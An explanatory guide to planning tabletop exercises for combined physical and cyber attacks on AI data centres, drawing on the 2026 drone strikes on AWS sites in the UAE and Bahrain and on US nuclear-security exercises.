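# Tabletop exercises for combined physical and cyber attacks on AI data centres

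## What these exercises are and why AI data centres now need them

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage a real crisis talk through how they would respond to a scripted one, without touching any real system. A facilitator gives them the story piece by piece, in person or on a call. Exercise designers call each piece an inject. It might be a call from the fire brigade, an odd log entry or a question from a reporter. The players say what they would do, whom they would ring and what they would need permission for, while note-takers write it down. Afterwards the organisers produce an after-action report on what the exercise found and what should change.

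In the script for a combined attack on an AI data centre, something has damaged the site or cut its power, and someone may also have broken into its computers. The people who would have to respond, many of whom may never have met, work for the company that runs the building, the company whose AI models run inside it, the emergency services and several parts of government.

The US government's exercise doctrine, the *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), separates exercises in which people talk, such as tabletops, from operations-based exercises in which they act, such as live drills. *Exercise Descriptions*, a guide from the US disaster agency FEMA, defines operations-based exercises by actual reaction to the scenario, such as mobilising people and equipment. In a data centre drill, technicians might be timed as they start the generators, or guards might clear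 a hall. Larger operations-based exercises involve several organisations and real fire engines.

A cyber range is a practice environment for technical staff. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in *Cyber Ranges* as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems and tools, connected to a simulated internet. Security analysts use it for hands-on practice in finding and removing intruders.

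A competitive wargame adds a live opponent. One team plays the attacker, another plays the defender, and each side's moves change what the other faces next. In most tabletops, the attack follows its script whatever the players do, but a tabletop becomes more like a wargame when the facilitator changes the next inject in response to the players' choices. FEMA notes that a game's designers can script the consequences of players' choices in advance or decide them during play.

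These formats test different things, so the choice between them matters. A tabletop is a discussion, so it can't show whether a generator starts, but it can show who believes they have the authority to turn the power back on, and whether more than one participant believes this of themselves.

### The parts of a frontier compute cluster

A frontier compute cluster is a data centre campus with enough AI chips, run as one system, to train or serve the most capable models. The operator is the company that runs the campus. The AI developer is the company that trains the models and owns their weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Sometimes one company is both. If they are separate, the operator may know the state of the cooling in detail but not what the chips were computing when the cooling failed.

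| Part | What it does | What losing it means |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Brings in electricity from the public network | The campus lives on backup power until that runs out, or shuts down |
| Backup power | Batteries and generators carry some or all of the load in an outage | The next interruption stops the machines at once, and unsaved work disappears |
| Cooling | Takes heat away from the chips | The chips have to shut down quickly, even if the electricity is still on |
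| Control systems | The computers that run power, cooling, doors and fire protection | Staff have to run the building by hand and cannot trust what the screens show |
| Network | Connects the chips to each other and the campus to the world | Training stops, users lose the service, and staff elsewhere go blind |
| Chips | Do the computing | Work stops until replacements arrive, possibly months later |
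| Model weights | Are the trained model | If the only copy burns, the developer must train again; if someone copies them, that person has the model for good |
| Staff | Run, repair and guard the site | Nobody is there to carry out what others decide |

Weights differ from everything else in the table because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place. The machines keep running and the building looks undamaged, but no repair can undo the theft. The harm to a training run in progress depends largely on its checkpoints, the saved copies from which the run can restart. If a recent checkpoint is stored elsewhere, a developer whose hall is destroyed loses the hall and a few hours of computing. If every checkpoint was in the hall, the whole run may be lost.

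### The strikes of March 2026

Before 2026, military attacks on commercial data centres were mostly hypothetical. In the first days of that year's US-Israeli war on Iran, Iranian drones damaged two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing arm. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, tentatively described this as the first time anyone had deliberately targeted data centres for air strikes in a conflict.

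AWS sells computing by region. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explained that each region is divided into at least three availability zones, which are groups of data centres separated from each other but within 100 kilometres. A customer who spreads work across zones should survive the loss of one. AWS posts outage notices on a public dashboard, and several tracking services keep timestamped copies, so it's possible to follow what customers knew almost hour by hour.

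The first impact came at about 12:30 UTC (4:30 p.m. in Dubai) on Sunday 1 March. Twenty-one minutes later, AWS reported that it was investigating issues with its services in the UAE region. Over the next two and a half hours, it attributed the trouble to a "localized power issue" in one zone, advised customers to use the other zones, and said it expected recovery within hours, according to notices preserved in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026).

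AWS did not mention an impact until 17:41 UTC. Its notice, which appears in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), refers to "objects that struck the data center, creating sparks and fire". The fire department had shut off power to the building and its generators, and AWS was waiting for permission to turn it back on. This shutdown is worth including in any scenario because AWS tells customers that its sites have redundant power to keep them running through an emergency, but here firefighters had a good reason to keep the generators off.

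At 05:56 UTC the next morning, 2 March, AWS reported errors in one Bahrain zone, and an hour later it again blamed a localised power issue. At 06:46, according to Pingoru, it confirmed that a second UAE zone had lost power and that customers could no longer start new servers anywhere in the UAE region. Reuters still referred to unidentified "objects" that day, in a story The Express Tribune ran as *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026).

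AWS first mentioned drones at 00:22 UTC on 3 March, almost 36 hours after the first impact. It wrote in a notice, which Pingoru also keeps, that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and that another had come down close to one in Bahrain. It reported structural damage, failed power delivery and, in some places, further damage from the water used in firefighting. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) confirms that this was the company's first public mention of drones. The 36 hours are how long AWS took to tell its customers, and people on site with a fire in front of them must have known much earlier that something had hit the building.

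Across the two regions, customers had trouble with rented servers, file storage, databases, the monitoring service and the console for managing them. The effects reached the public quickly. The bank ADCB lost its mobile app and contact centre, Emirates NBD had trouble with phone banking, and the fintech firms Sarwa and Hubpay reported problems, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. The ride-hailing company Careem was fully back by Tuesday 3 March. ADCB's message to customers, reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes*, blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" and did not mention the war. Still, Chan judged the disruption localised and limited compared with earlier AWS outages, in which faulty software had taken down services around the world.

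AWS's advice to customers changed as fast as its diagnosis. In the first hours of trouble in Bahrain, it told customers to use the region's other zones. By the evening of 2 March it was suggesting that those who could back up data outside the region consider doing so, and on 3 March it strongly recommended that customers leave the Middle East regions. That afternoon, just over two days after the first impact, it stopped its regular public updates and began writing to affected customers directly.

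Nation Thailand's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity* reported that drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and Amazon again asked customers to keep moving out. After a reported strike on 1 April, Bahrain's Interior Ministry said there was a fire at "a facility of a company" following an Iranian attack but didn't name the company, according to Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*. Amazon declined to comment on any specific strike. AWS later confirmed that it lost a second Bahrain zone in April, and the whole region with it. The change of advice mattered because anyone who had followed the first advice and moved only to a neighbouring zone was now cut off from everything. The database company MongoDB told its customers in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that their Bahrain workloads weren't running and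 couldn't be changed or moved.

In September AWS gave up on part of the data. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, dates the announcement to Tuesday 15 September. Put side by side, the company's estimates look like this:

| AWS notice | What it told customers about recovery | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March, 14:09 UTC | UAE: "multiple hours away" | IsDown |
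| 2 March, 14:23 UTC | Bahrain: at least a day | Pingoru |
| 3 March, 00:22 UTC | Both regions: "prolonged" | Pingoru |
| 30 April | Both regions: several months | MongoDB |
| 15 September | No recovery of data held only in Bahrain or only in one UAE zone | Haranas |

The early estimates were reasonable for a power failure, which is what AWS had told customers it was dealing with. Later estimates also had to account for new damage, so the errors in the table weren't all due to bad forecasting. A scenario writer can use the table as a realistic model of how the players' understanding of the situation becomes less accurate over time.

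Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, which carries AWS's later statements, still showed major outages in the Bahrain and UAE regions in mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike. Pingoru incorrectly marks the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, and a planner could easily copy that number. AWS says it is replacing equipment in the UAE, and it has promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027. Most customers recovered much sooner by restarting somewhere else from backups or from data they could still reach.

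A frontier compute cluster might not have that option. AWS built its regions so that neighbouring data centres could take over, but InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the Bahrain damage went beyond what the company had designed for. A cluster that works as one system on one campus has no neighbouring data centre to take over a training run, so the developer would need another cluster of similar size with spare capacity. Justin Copie, who heads an AWS partner firm, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce computing capacity already is.

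AI sites also appear to be becoming targets in their own right. Iran's Fars News Agency presented the Bahrain strike as a way to identify how such centres support the enemy's military and intelligence work. The US military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's AI model Claude for some intelligence functions, though Kahn found no public information on whether the strikes affected any of this work. In July, Iranian state media claimed that cruise missiles had destroyed the Bahrain site, but no other source is given for the claim. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* noted that Iran's Revolutionary Guards had also directly threatened OpenAI's Stargate data centre in the UAE. An operator has to plan for that public threat whether or not the missile claim is true.

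### Why a combined attack is harder to manage

AWS's notices give no sign of an intrusion alongside the drones. This was close to the easiest version of the problem, a physical attack during a war by an attacker who wanted the credit, yet customers waited 36 hours for a plain account. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies critical infrastructure at King's College London, told Kahn to expect both cyber and physical attacks on data centres that carry military information. Kallenborn had also spoken to senior officials around the world and reported that almost none were working through such risks systematically.

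The difficulty is partly that attacks and equipment faults can produce the same symptoms. From a monitoring desk, a server hall that has lost power looks much the same whether the cause was a drone, a failed transformer or a tampered control system. AWS used the phrase "localized power issue" three times, each for a newly affected zone. The phrase was accurate each time, but it would also have been accurate for a cyberattack on the building's controls.

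Physical damage helps hide a cyber intrusion. After a strike, machines drop off the network, thousands of alarms go off, staff log in from unusual places, and unfamiliar contractors arrive with tools. Security teams normally look for anomalies like these, but for several days such anomalies would be widespread and expected. The teams' monitoring tools might also work less well. The drone strikes degraded several AWS services, including the one customers use to monitor their own systems.

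An intrusion can also hide physical damage or create false signs of it. Once staff suspect the control systems, they can't trust the temperatures shown on screen. Someone has to go in and check, but if there is a fire, the officer in charge of the response may refuse to let them in.

A combined attack also brings together responders whose needs conflict. Firefighters, police and perhaps the armed forces deal with the damaged building, while the operator's security team, the AI developer and a national cyber agency deal with the intruder. A fire officer wants the electricity off, but an investigator may want machines left on, because evidence in their memory is lost when the power goes off. The engineers want to restart as soon as they get permission, but the security team wants to check the control systems before anyone relies on them. Each is following a sensible procedure, but the procedures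 weren't written to be used together, and it's often unclear which takes priority.

Combined attacks are awkward to handle when the right response to one half makes the other half worse. AWS told customers to copy their data out of the region, and the September announcement shows how good that advice was. For an AI developer, following it means sending checkpoints and weights off site in bulk and in a hurry. On a network monitor, that looks a lot like theft, and an intruder might be able to steal the data during the transfer. Blocking all transfers makes the weights harder to steal, but may leave the only copy in a building that could be hit again. No technical measurement can settle this, so someone has to choose, probably before knowing whether there is an intruder. Discussing the choice beforehand with the people who might have to make it is an inexpensive way to find out whether any of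 them thinks it is their responsibility.

A combined attack is not necessarily the most likely kind, because coordination is hard for attackers too and a drone strike puts every security team in the region on alert. But the physical and cyber incidents don't need to have the same cause. Responders would face much the same problems if an unrelated intruder took advantage of the confusion, or if a false intrusion alarm came on the day of a real fire.

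### What the public record holds

As of early December 2026, there is no public after-action report from an exercise on exactly this scenario, a combined physical and cyber attack on a frontier compute cluster. Someone may well have run one privately, and operators and governments have obvious reasons not to publish what went wrong.

The evidence therefore comes from the closest exercises: US federal ones on cyber incidents that involve AI, the GridEx series on attacks against the North American power grid, exercises on drones, and the AI crisis exercises of the research institute RAND. How far their results apply to AI data centres depends on the question. A grid exercise is decent evidence of how companies and officials would communicate during a long power failure, since many of the same organisations would be involved, but it is no evidence of what a developer would do about model weights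 that may have been stolen.

The designers of an exercise decide how long events take in it, so its timeline is little evidence of how long they would take in reality. Real incidents such as the AWS strikes are a better guide to timing, even though there are very few of them and the companies involved chose what to make public.

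## Choosing the purpose, the format and the players

A planner who wants to run this scenario has no published exercise to copy, but can adapt plenty of general guidance. In the United States the natural starting point is HSEEP. FEMA reviews it every six years or as needed, so a successor to the 2020 version may be due. The programme was still in use in June 2026, when FEMA published a proposal to extend its reporting forms in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. Under HSEEP, planners decide what they want to learn before they write a scenario, an order worth keeping because they may be tempted to start with the drones.

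### What the exercise is for

If an operator wants to test an existing plan, the planner needs objectives that someone can check. In FEMA's example, city staff must send a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of hearing about it, following a named annex of the city's emergency plan. For an AI cluster, the players might have 30 minutes of scenario time to identify who must approve turning the power back on and what that person will require first. The note-takers need the written plan with them to record where the discussion departs from it.

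An exercise meant to find missing plans has no right answer to check against, and a scenario built around the existing plan will steer players away from the gaps. It's better to pick events that no plan covers, such as an urgent transfer of checkpoints during a suspected intrusion, and ask open questions. One of the 14 papers on tabletops reviewed in *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes that participants bring their own unsolved problems. Finding missing plans is probably the right purpose for a first exercise on a cluster, since the operator, the developer and the fire service are likely to have written their plans separately.

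Training individuals requires more, shorter sessions and quick feedback. Feedback is a weak point of tabletops. Only three of the 14 papers dealt with assessing participants, and Vykopal and colleagues note that instructors can take days or weeks to give them feedback. Hays and White (2024), in *Using LLMs for Tabletop Exercises within the Security Domain*, propose "micro-tabletops", in which one or more engineers work through a small scenario with a chatbot, perhaps every week. These sessions let engineers practise their own jobs with little time and few people, but won't teach them to negotiate with a fire officer.

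An exercise meant to provide evidence for policy needs several comparable sessions, with the same scenario and questions each time and at most one deliberate change. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, for example, lists the issues that dominated discussion across three sessions. A facilitator who invents a detail to help one group spoils the comparison. Such improvisation is useful when the exercise is meant to find missing plans, because it lets the group explore any gap it discovers.

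These purposes can conflict. A site manager who thinks their bosses are grading them is unlikely to volunteer that nobody has checked the emergency phone list for two years. FEMA wants facilitators to remind players that they are making decisions in a "no-fault environment", which is hard to reconcile with marking them individually.

### What different formats cost and reveal

| Format | Length | Main costs | What it can reveal | What it will probably miss |
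|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior discussion | About two hours | Leaders' time; a small team to write the scenario | Who thinks they can decide, and what they would want to know first | Whether staff could carry out the decision |
| Tabletop across organisations | Half a day | About three months of planning; often $30,000 to $50,000 if an outside firm runs it | Procedures that conflict, and disputes over authority | Delays in communication, because everyone is in the same room |
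| Play from participants' own workplaces | One day to several | A local organiser in every organisation; staff away from normal work | Unanswered messages, slow handovers, wrong phone numbers | Leaders' reasoning, unless an observer sits with them |

The prices are Hays and White's figures for company security exercises, and they don't include the players' time.

A planner can expect at most about two hours from ministers or chief executives, which is the length RAND uses for its AI crisis exercises. That leaves little room for a long story. ISIS Malaysia's *Tabletop exercise on cyber crisis with Malaysia’s security sector* reports on an exercise the think tank ran, which compressed a four-week campaign of attacks into three short phases. Players became immersed only in the latter half of the second phase, and they dropped investigations they had opened in the first because later updates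 never followed them up. The organisers recommend a full day next time. A planner who can't get a full day should probably cut the story to one phase.

The half-day format has the most ready-made material, thanks to CISA, the US cyber defence agency. Its *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) has a model agenda with 170 minutes of modules on the threat, the incident and the recovery, then a 20-minute debrief known as a hot wash. CISA considers a single group best for 25 to 30 players. That gives each player about six minutes to talk, so the planner should choose only three or four decisions. A session can be larger if players split into tables. More than 50 experts from government and industry attended CISA's first exercise on an AI security incident, according to SecurityWeek.

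France's REMPAR25 is a good model for an exercise played from the workplace. ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency, ran it for one day in September 2025, and many organisations took part simultaneously on their own premises. Afnic, which manages the .fr internet domain, has described the injects it received. ANSSI wrote them, local organisers could adapt them, and they arrived through each organisation's normal email or messaging system. In one, an employee wanted to go to a supermarket and buy a new computer. In another, an attacker posed as a cybersecurity company and asked for access to the data centre. The second inject would work very well in an exercise about a damaged AI campus, because staff there would be expecting unfamiliar contractors. ANSSI has released a kit so that organisations can replay the day.

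This format can run for several days, as GridEx does, and can be very large. Pisonero Hernández, in *EU tests cybersecurity reserve in joint exercise simulating cyberattacks on rail networks*, reports more than 5,000 participants in an EU-wide exercise in June 2026. An operator running its first exercise doesn't need anything like this, because there is little point in measuring how fast a message travels between two companies that haven't agreed who should send it.

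Experts disagree about how much pressure to put on players. CISA describes a tabletop as "stress-free" and encourages players to take their time, while Vykopal and colleagues say that tabletops deliberately overwhelm people with information. Rear Admiral Fadhil Abdul Rahman of the Malaysian armed forces warned when he opened the Malaysian exercise that comfortable, predictable scenarios prepare people for an ideal world. Much of this disagreement goes away once the purpose is clear. Players need time to think if they are looking for gaps in their plans, but a plan that calls for a decision within 15 minutes needs a timed test.

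### Planning steps and lead times

CISA's handbook turns HSEEP into 14 steps, which the table condenses.

| When | What the planners do |
|---|---|
| Three months before | Choose the planning team; agree the concept and objectives |
| Two and a half months before | Choose the scenario, format, date and venue |
| Six to eight weeks before | Find facilitators and note-takers; review the draft scenario and questions |
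| Five to seven weeks before | Send invitations |
| Three to four weeks before | Finish the documents |
| Two weeks before | Hold the final planning meeting, after which nothing major changes |
| One week before | Print the documents |
| Three to four weeks after | Draft the after-action report |
| Five to six weeks after | Meet to agree each correction, its owner and its deadline |
| Within two weeks of that meeting | Finish and distribute the report |

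The whole process takes about five months. A small team can merge the first two meetings. The written output also takes significant time. In its June notice, FEMA estimated that 471 HSEEP submissions a year, a mix of after-action reports, preparedness plans and requests for support, would take about 31 hours each, or 14,458 hours in total.

CISA's free packages include an invitation letter, slides, a feedback form and a template for the after-action report. The core document is the situation manual, which contains the scenario and discussion questions for the players, and the library has more than 100 samples, according to a CISA fact sheet (2023). The most relevant category is "cyber-physical convergence", which covers digital attacks with physical effects and physical attacks with digital effects. A planner would still have to add everything about models, weights and checkpoints.

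CISA says that members of the planning team should not play, because they know what is coming. FEMA calls them "trusted agents" and lets them both plan and play if resources are short, provided they don't reveal what they know. Separating the roles is difficult on a cluster, where the engineer who best understands the cooling is needed both to check the scenario and to respond to it. One solution is to put the engineer's deputy on the planning team and have the engineer play.

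### The seats an attack on a cluster requires

CISA wants players who have the authority to speak for their organisations. Its handbook suggests a planning team drawn from management, engineering, security, police, regulators and suppliers, among others. That is a good list for an ordinary industrial site, but it has no AI developer on it. A combined attack on a cluster needs at least these twelve seats:

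| Seat | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Site manager | Players assume generators, spare parts and staff that the site may not have |
| Security chief | Nobody connects the alarm on a door with the strange login an hour earlier |
| AI developer | Nobody knows where the copies of the weights and checkpoints are, or what losing them would mean |
| Cloud customers | Players underestimate the harm outside the campus and assume that customers can simply move |
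| Electric utility, which delivers power to the site | Players assume that reconnection takes one phone call |
| Grid operator, which balances supply and demand across the region | Players restart the campus whenever they like, ignoring what a huge load does to the network |
| Local police and fire | Engineers walk back into the building and turn on the power without asking |
| Federal investigators | Staff wipe and rebuild machines, and nobody objects that they are destroying evidence |
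| National cyber agency | Players treat a campaign against several sites as a local problem |
| National security staff | Nobody can speak for the government on military protection or on blaming another state |
| Communications | The operator, the developer and the police contradict each other in public |
| Legal | Players promise to share things they can't share, or keep back things they could |

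If the operator and the developer are the same company, two different people should still take those seats.

Some of the organisations invited will not come. In operations-based exercises, FEMA uses a simulation cell, a group of exercise staff who send messages on behalf of absent organisations, and a facilitator can do the same at a tabletop. But a simulated fire officer will raise only the objections that the scenario's author expected. It's fairly safe to simulate an angry customer, whose demands are easy to guess, but if the fire service or the grid operator can't come, it may be worth changing the date.

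Inviting the right agencies doesn't guarantee that their players will talk to each other. ISIS Malaysia found that players stayed within their own agencies' responsibilities, even though the facilitators had told them that coordination was welcome. Its report gives several possible explanations, including that players were trying to stay in role and that the agencies had no relationships or protocols to draw on. The exercise couldn't show which was true, though staying in role would be a flaw in the exercise and a lack of relationships or protocols would be a serious finding about the country. A planner can reduce this ambiguity by giving one player a fact that another needs. If the utility's player knows that the power failed before the first explosion and never tells the investigators, role-playing is a much less likely explanation.

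### The wargamer's trilemma

*Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes a "trilemma" in designing wargames for research, in which more analytical utility, contextual realism or engaging play tends to mean less of the other two. Analytical utility means that the game produces data that can answer a research question, contextual realism means that it is faithful to the real world, and engaging play means that players care what happens. Realistic detail makes it harder to tell which detail caused a decision, and too much of it makes a game unplayable, as when a player running a country also has to choose her troops' rations and uniforms. Simplicity helps the analysis until players get bored and start choosing at random. More options keep them interested, but then the researcher needs more sessions to get a statistically significant result.

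Three wargames show how designers choose a format and players. In the International Crisis War Game, experts spend three hours responding to a scripted adversary in a world of fictional countries. This makes sessions easy to compare, but nothing players do in the first round changes the second. Island Intercept pits the United States against China, with live players on both sides. It is more engaging, though players may act out a caricature of the US or Chinese government. For a third game, Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano wrote four versions of a briefing packet, modelled on real National Security Council papers, and compared the responses of more than 250 players.

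Nobody will be able to recruit 250 players who run frontier compute clusters. A government that wanted that many players could give a simplified game to students and officials, but the results would be weak evidence of what a site manager would do. An operator with one group and one afternoon will get a case study at best, so it usually makes sense to give up analytical utility.

An exercise can be set at the real campus or a fictional one. Using the real campus lets players work with their real plans and phone lists, but the notes become a guide to the site's weaknesses, and competitors can't take part. A fictional campus avoids both problems, but players will fill in what the designer leaves out. In SIGNAL, a game that Reddie and colleagues worked on, players treated the large country at the top of an unlabelled map as Russia. Players who hear only that a cluster is "in the desert" will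 probably picture a particular company's site and assume it has that company's backup power. The designer should state the facts that decisions depend on, such as how long the batteries last and where the latest checkpoint is, but omit technical detail that only the engineers could follow, such as a full cooling diagram.

### A reusable design from the AI Action Summit

ANSSI ran a crisis exercise in Paris on 11 February 2025 as part of the international AI Action Summit. ANSSI's *AI & Cyber* (2025) reports 200 professionals of 20 nationalities, with 50 facilitators and observers. The organisers spread the different kinds of expertise evenly across several crisis rooms. Each room had two facilitators, one who knew crisis management and one who knew AI security. An exercise for an AI cluster would also need someone who understands power and buildings.

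The free English-language kit gives players a guide with information on the situation and the guiding questions. Facilitators also get a briefing, marked as not for players, that explains the whole attack. In ANSSI's story, a state-backed group has entered an AI supplier's systems before play begins. In the second phase, unrelated opportunists exploit a publicly known flaw in the supplier's office assistant and steal data from a fictional finance company. In the third, the stolen data appears online, and a false alarm from a camera system the state-backed group has tampered with leads to the evacuation of a fictional airport.

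Players who see a leak and an evacuation that both involve the same supplier could reasonably conclude that one attacker was responsible for both, although the facilitators know there are two. An exercise about a cluster could easily use the same structure, with a fire instead of the evacuation and an intruder unconnected to the fire. The facilitators need a fixed account of what happened, or they will give different answers in different rooms.

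The guiding questions need more work. Several of the 11 ask about general policy, such as how an organisation chooses an AI supplier, and the answers in ANSSI's *Synthèse des échanges des participants autour des questions directrices* are mostly general good practice. In one more specific answer, participants said they would disconnect a compromised system from the internet but leave its power on to preserve evidence. This is sensible in an office, but the fire brigade may cut the power to a burning data hall regardless, as it did in the UAE. ANSSI lists industry, cybersecurity, AI and crisis management among the participants' backgrounds, but not the fire service. A better question for a cluster would be who tells the fire officer that the machines hold evidence, and what the investigators do if the officer still cuts the power.

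### Rules that let competitors speak freely

If rival operators or developers take part, they have reason to worry that what they admit will reach customers, regulators or the press. Many organisers use the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. ANSSI's summary similarly sets out the answers question by question without naming anyone, and ANSSI states that the recommendations commit neither participants nor organisers.

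Exercise documents also need rules on labelling and who can see them. CISA keeps its planners' handbook away from players and puts the facilitators' spare questions in a separate document. Under HSEEP, all exercise material carries a label identifying it as exercise material. The label matters most when injects arrive by email, because someone could forward a fake attack report to a person who thinks it is real. To limit sharing, security teams often use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of colour labels that runs from red (only for the people in the room) to clear (for anyone).

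FEMA advises keeping journalists out of sensitive discussions and avoiding filming. Any press release should leave out scenario details. If an exercise uses classified information, FEMA wants separate control rooms for classified and unclassified material. For an exercise about a cluster, it's simpler to keep the whole session unclassified. Otherwise the AI developer's staff, who may have no security clearance, might have to leave when the other players need to ask them about the model weights.

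CISA leaves the decision on who receives the after-action report to a meeting five or six weeks after the exercise. That is too late for companies that compete with each other, which need to know before they speak. The organisers could write a shared report on problems between organisations and a private report for each company on its own gaps. They should also ask the local police and fire departments whether they receive FEMA grants, because some of these grants require recipients to submit exercise reports.

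Competition law is another reason to have a lawyer present. Rivals should not discuss prices, customers or future capacity, but an attack on a cluster quickly raises the question of whether another company could lend the developer chips. The facilitator can ask whether an agreement for such a loan exists and who would decide, without discussing amounts.

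## Writing the scenario and setting the clock

The easiest mistake in writing a scenario is to write two separate stories, one about hackers for the cybersecurity team and one about an explosion for the guards, and run them side by side. The players then split into two groups, each handles its own half, and nobody learns how the two attacks affect each other.

Ready-made material covers only part of what a planner needs. MRO's *GridEx VIII*, from a regional body that oversees grid reliability, describes a kit for small electricity companies called "GridEx-in-a-Box", which has two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber. CISA's *Cyber-Physical Convergence Scenarios* connect physical and cyber events. The closest free template is probably CISA's *Emergency Services Sector Tabletop Exercise Situation Manual* (2020). It combines a cyber incident and a vehicle bomb in one scenario, with three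 modules covering the build-up of the threat, the response and keeping services running. A planner could borrow that outline but would still have to work out how the cyber and physical events connect at a data centre.

### Making each half change the other

A writer can check whether the physical and cyber halves of the draft are connected by removing each in turn and asking whether the players would still make the same decisions about the other. If they would in both cases, the draft contains two separate exercises rather than a combined one.

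Suppose a guard finds a hole in the perimeter fence at night. Normally the supervisor would look at the cameras, see where the intruder went and send two people there. But the camera shows an undamaged fence and no guard, even though she says she is waving at the lens. The supervisor has to have the site searched on foot, which takes most of the guards and leaves the data halls protected only by electronic locks. Those locks run on the same network as the camera. The cybersecurity team would like to disconnect that network, but nobody in the room is sure whether the doors would then stay locked.

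Cooling works the same way. An engineer who doubts the temperature on a screen would usually walk in with a thermometer, but the guards won't allow that while an intruder may be in the building, so the physical incident prevents the usual check on the cyber one. The bad readings also deprive the guards of their usual way of finding the intruder.

Writers can also link the physical and cyber halves by making both depend on the same scarce resource, such as the only electrician on the night shift or the one working phone line, or by making the remedy for one half worsen the other. For each doubtful reading, they should write down what is true, what the screen shows, and how players could find out. Finding out should be possible but take time or people. If it's impossible, the notes will record only players' guesses.

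Players may also discover that they can't recognise a false reading. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, which based its scenario on a 2022 attack on a Ukrainian electricity company, recommends recording normal operation and continuously monitoring the health of the sensors. A facilitator can test this by asking players what temperature the hall usually is at that hour. If they can look up the answer only in the system under suspicion, that is a finding for the after-action report.

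The order of events also affects what the exercise tests. *Red Kraken*, a 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS on a cyber wargame, recommends that exercises vary the warning time, the sequence of attacks and how far private companies cooperate. Starting with the cyber incident tests whether a digital warning reaches the guards, while starting with the explosion tests whether the security team keeps looking for an intruder when the blast has set off many of its alarms.

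### The Sandia and Idaho reactor exercise

Nuclear security specialists have worked on this problem in more detail than the data centre industry has in public. Sandia and Idaho National Laboratories, two US government laboratories, ran a tabletop exercise on combined attacks against a hypothetical power plant with three small reactors. *Cyber-Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (Evans, Sweet and colleagues, 2025; posted by Sandia in January 2026) describes the design and results. The cyberattacks affected only the plant's security systems, such as cameras, motion sensors and door locks, not the reactor controls.

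A red team attacked, a blue team defended and a green team refereed. Each team had one cybersecurity specialist and one physical security specialist, and a seventh person ran the simulation software. Before each scenario, the attackers and defenders spent about an hour planning in separate rooms, while the referees moved between them and ruled on whether each plan stayed within the agreed limits.

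Play began with the cyberattack. The attackers then moved on the ground until a guard or a sensor detected them, and the defenders could respond only after that. The referees stayed in the room throughout, but attackers and defenders took turns in it, so neither side heard the other's plans. This separation is the part of the design most worth copying, because in an ordinary tabletop everyone hears every inject, and the guards' representative learns of a strange login as soon as the security team does. An exercise on a cluster can avoid this by giving each inject only to the people who would really receive it.

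The laboratories also had a rule for settling arguments. Software simulated each exchange of fire 100 times, and the teams treated a person as out of play if they were out of action in at least 60 runs. A data centre exercise also needs an agreed way to decide questions such as whether a generator starts, or the site manager and the facilitator will lose time arguing about them. Rolling dice against odds that the engineers agreed beforehand would be enough.

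After play, all the teams held a hot wash together. The attackers explained how they would improve their plan, the defenders proposed changes to the plant, and the discussion produced ideas for further scenarios.

The attackers failed to cause a release of radiation in any of the four scenarios, although the defenders sometimes lost several people. The cyberattacks considerably delayed detection, and Evans and colleagues judge that with working cameras the guards would have noticed the attackers at the outer fence. But the cyberattacks couldn't disable the defences that didn't depend on a computer, which included guards looking out from their posts, the lighting and the physical barriers at the reactor buildings.

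The teams then replayed the third scenario with one addition, a centre whose analysts monitored the plant's security network. According to Evans and colleagues, very few nuclear plants, if any, actively do this. The analysts noticed unusual activity and told the shift supervisor, who put the guards on alert. This time the cameras and sensors kept working, and the guards stopped the attack just inside the outer fence without losing anyone, whereas they had lost one person in the original run. The players may have done better partly because they had already seen the attack. A replay is still useful and takes little extra effort. At a data centre, the planner could run the first hour again with a phone line between the cyber team and the guards' control room.

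The paper describes its own evaluation as not conclusive. Six specialists from two laboratories played both sides of four scenarios, with no plant manager, fire officer or press office present, so the exercise tested a plant's defences but revealed little about how organisations make decisions together. The finding about layers that don't depend on computers probably applies to data centres too, but the finding that the guards always won probably doesn't, because the plant had armed guards in blast-resistant towers.

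Hahn (2026), in *Cyber-Physical Attack*, reports on a follow-up that covered three reactor designs. The team reduced the cyberattacks to three effects: cameras failed to detect intruders, badge-operated doors no longer delayed them, and perimeter sensors stopped working. It then tried every combination of these effects. The team focused on effects because it could not quantify how likely an attack was to occur or succeed.

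The results depended heavily on the site. At a plant based on conventional security principles, the cyber effects never changed the outcome, because the attackers' physical tasks took too long even if they got inside unnoticed. At a very small reactor, the attackers could win without cyber effects, though these improved their chances. At the remaining site, the defenders won against each cyber effect on its own but lost to three of the four combinations.

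A computer simulation of a similar site showed the same pattern. Hahn's team ran all 16 on/off combinations of four security systems many times each. The defenders won at least 96 per cent of the time in 12 combinations, about 65 per cent in two and about 16 per cent in the other two.

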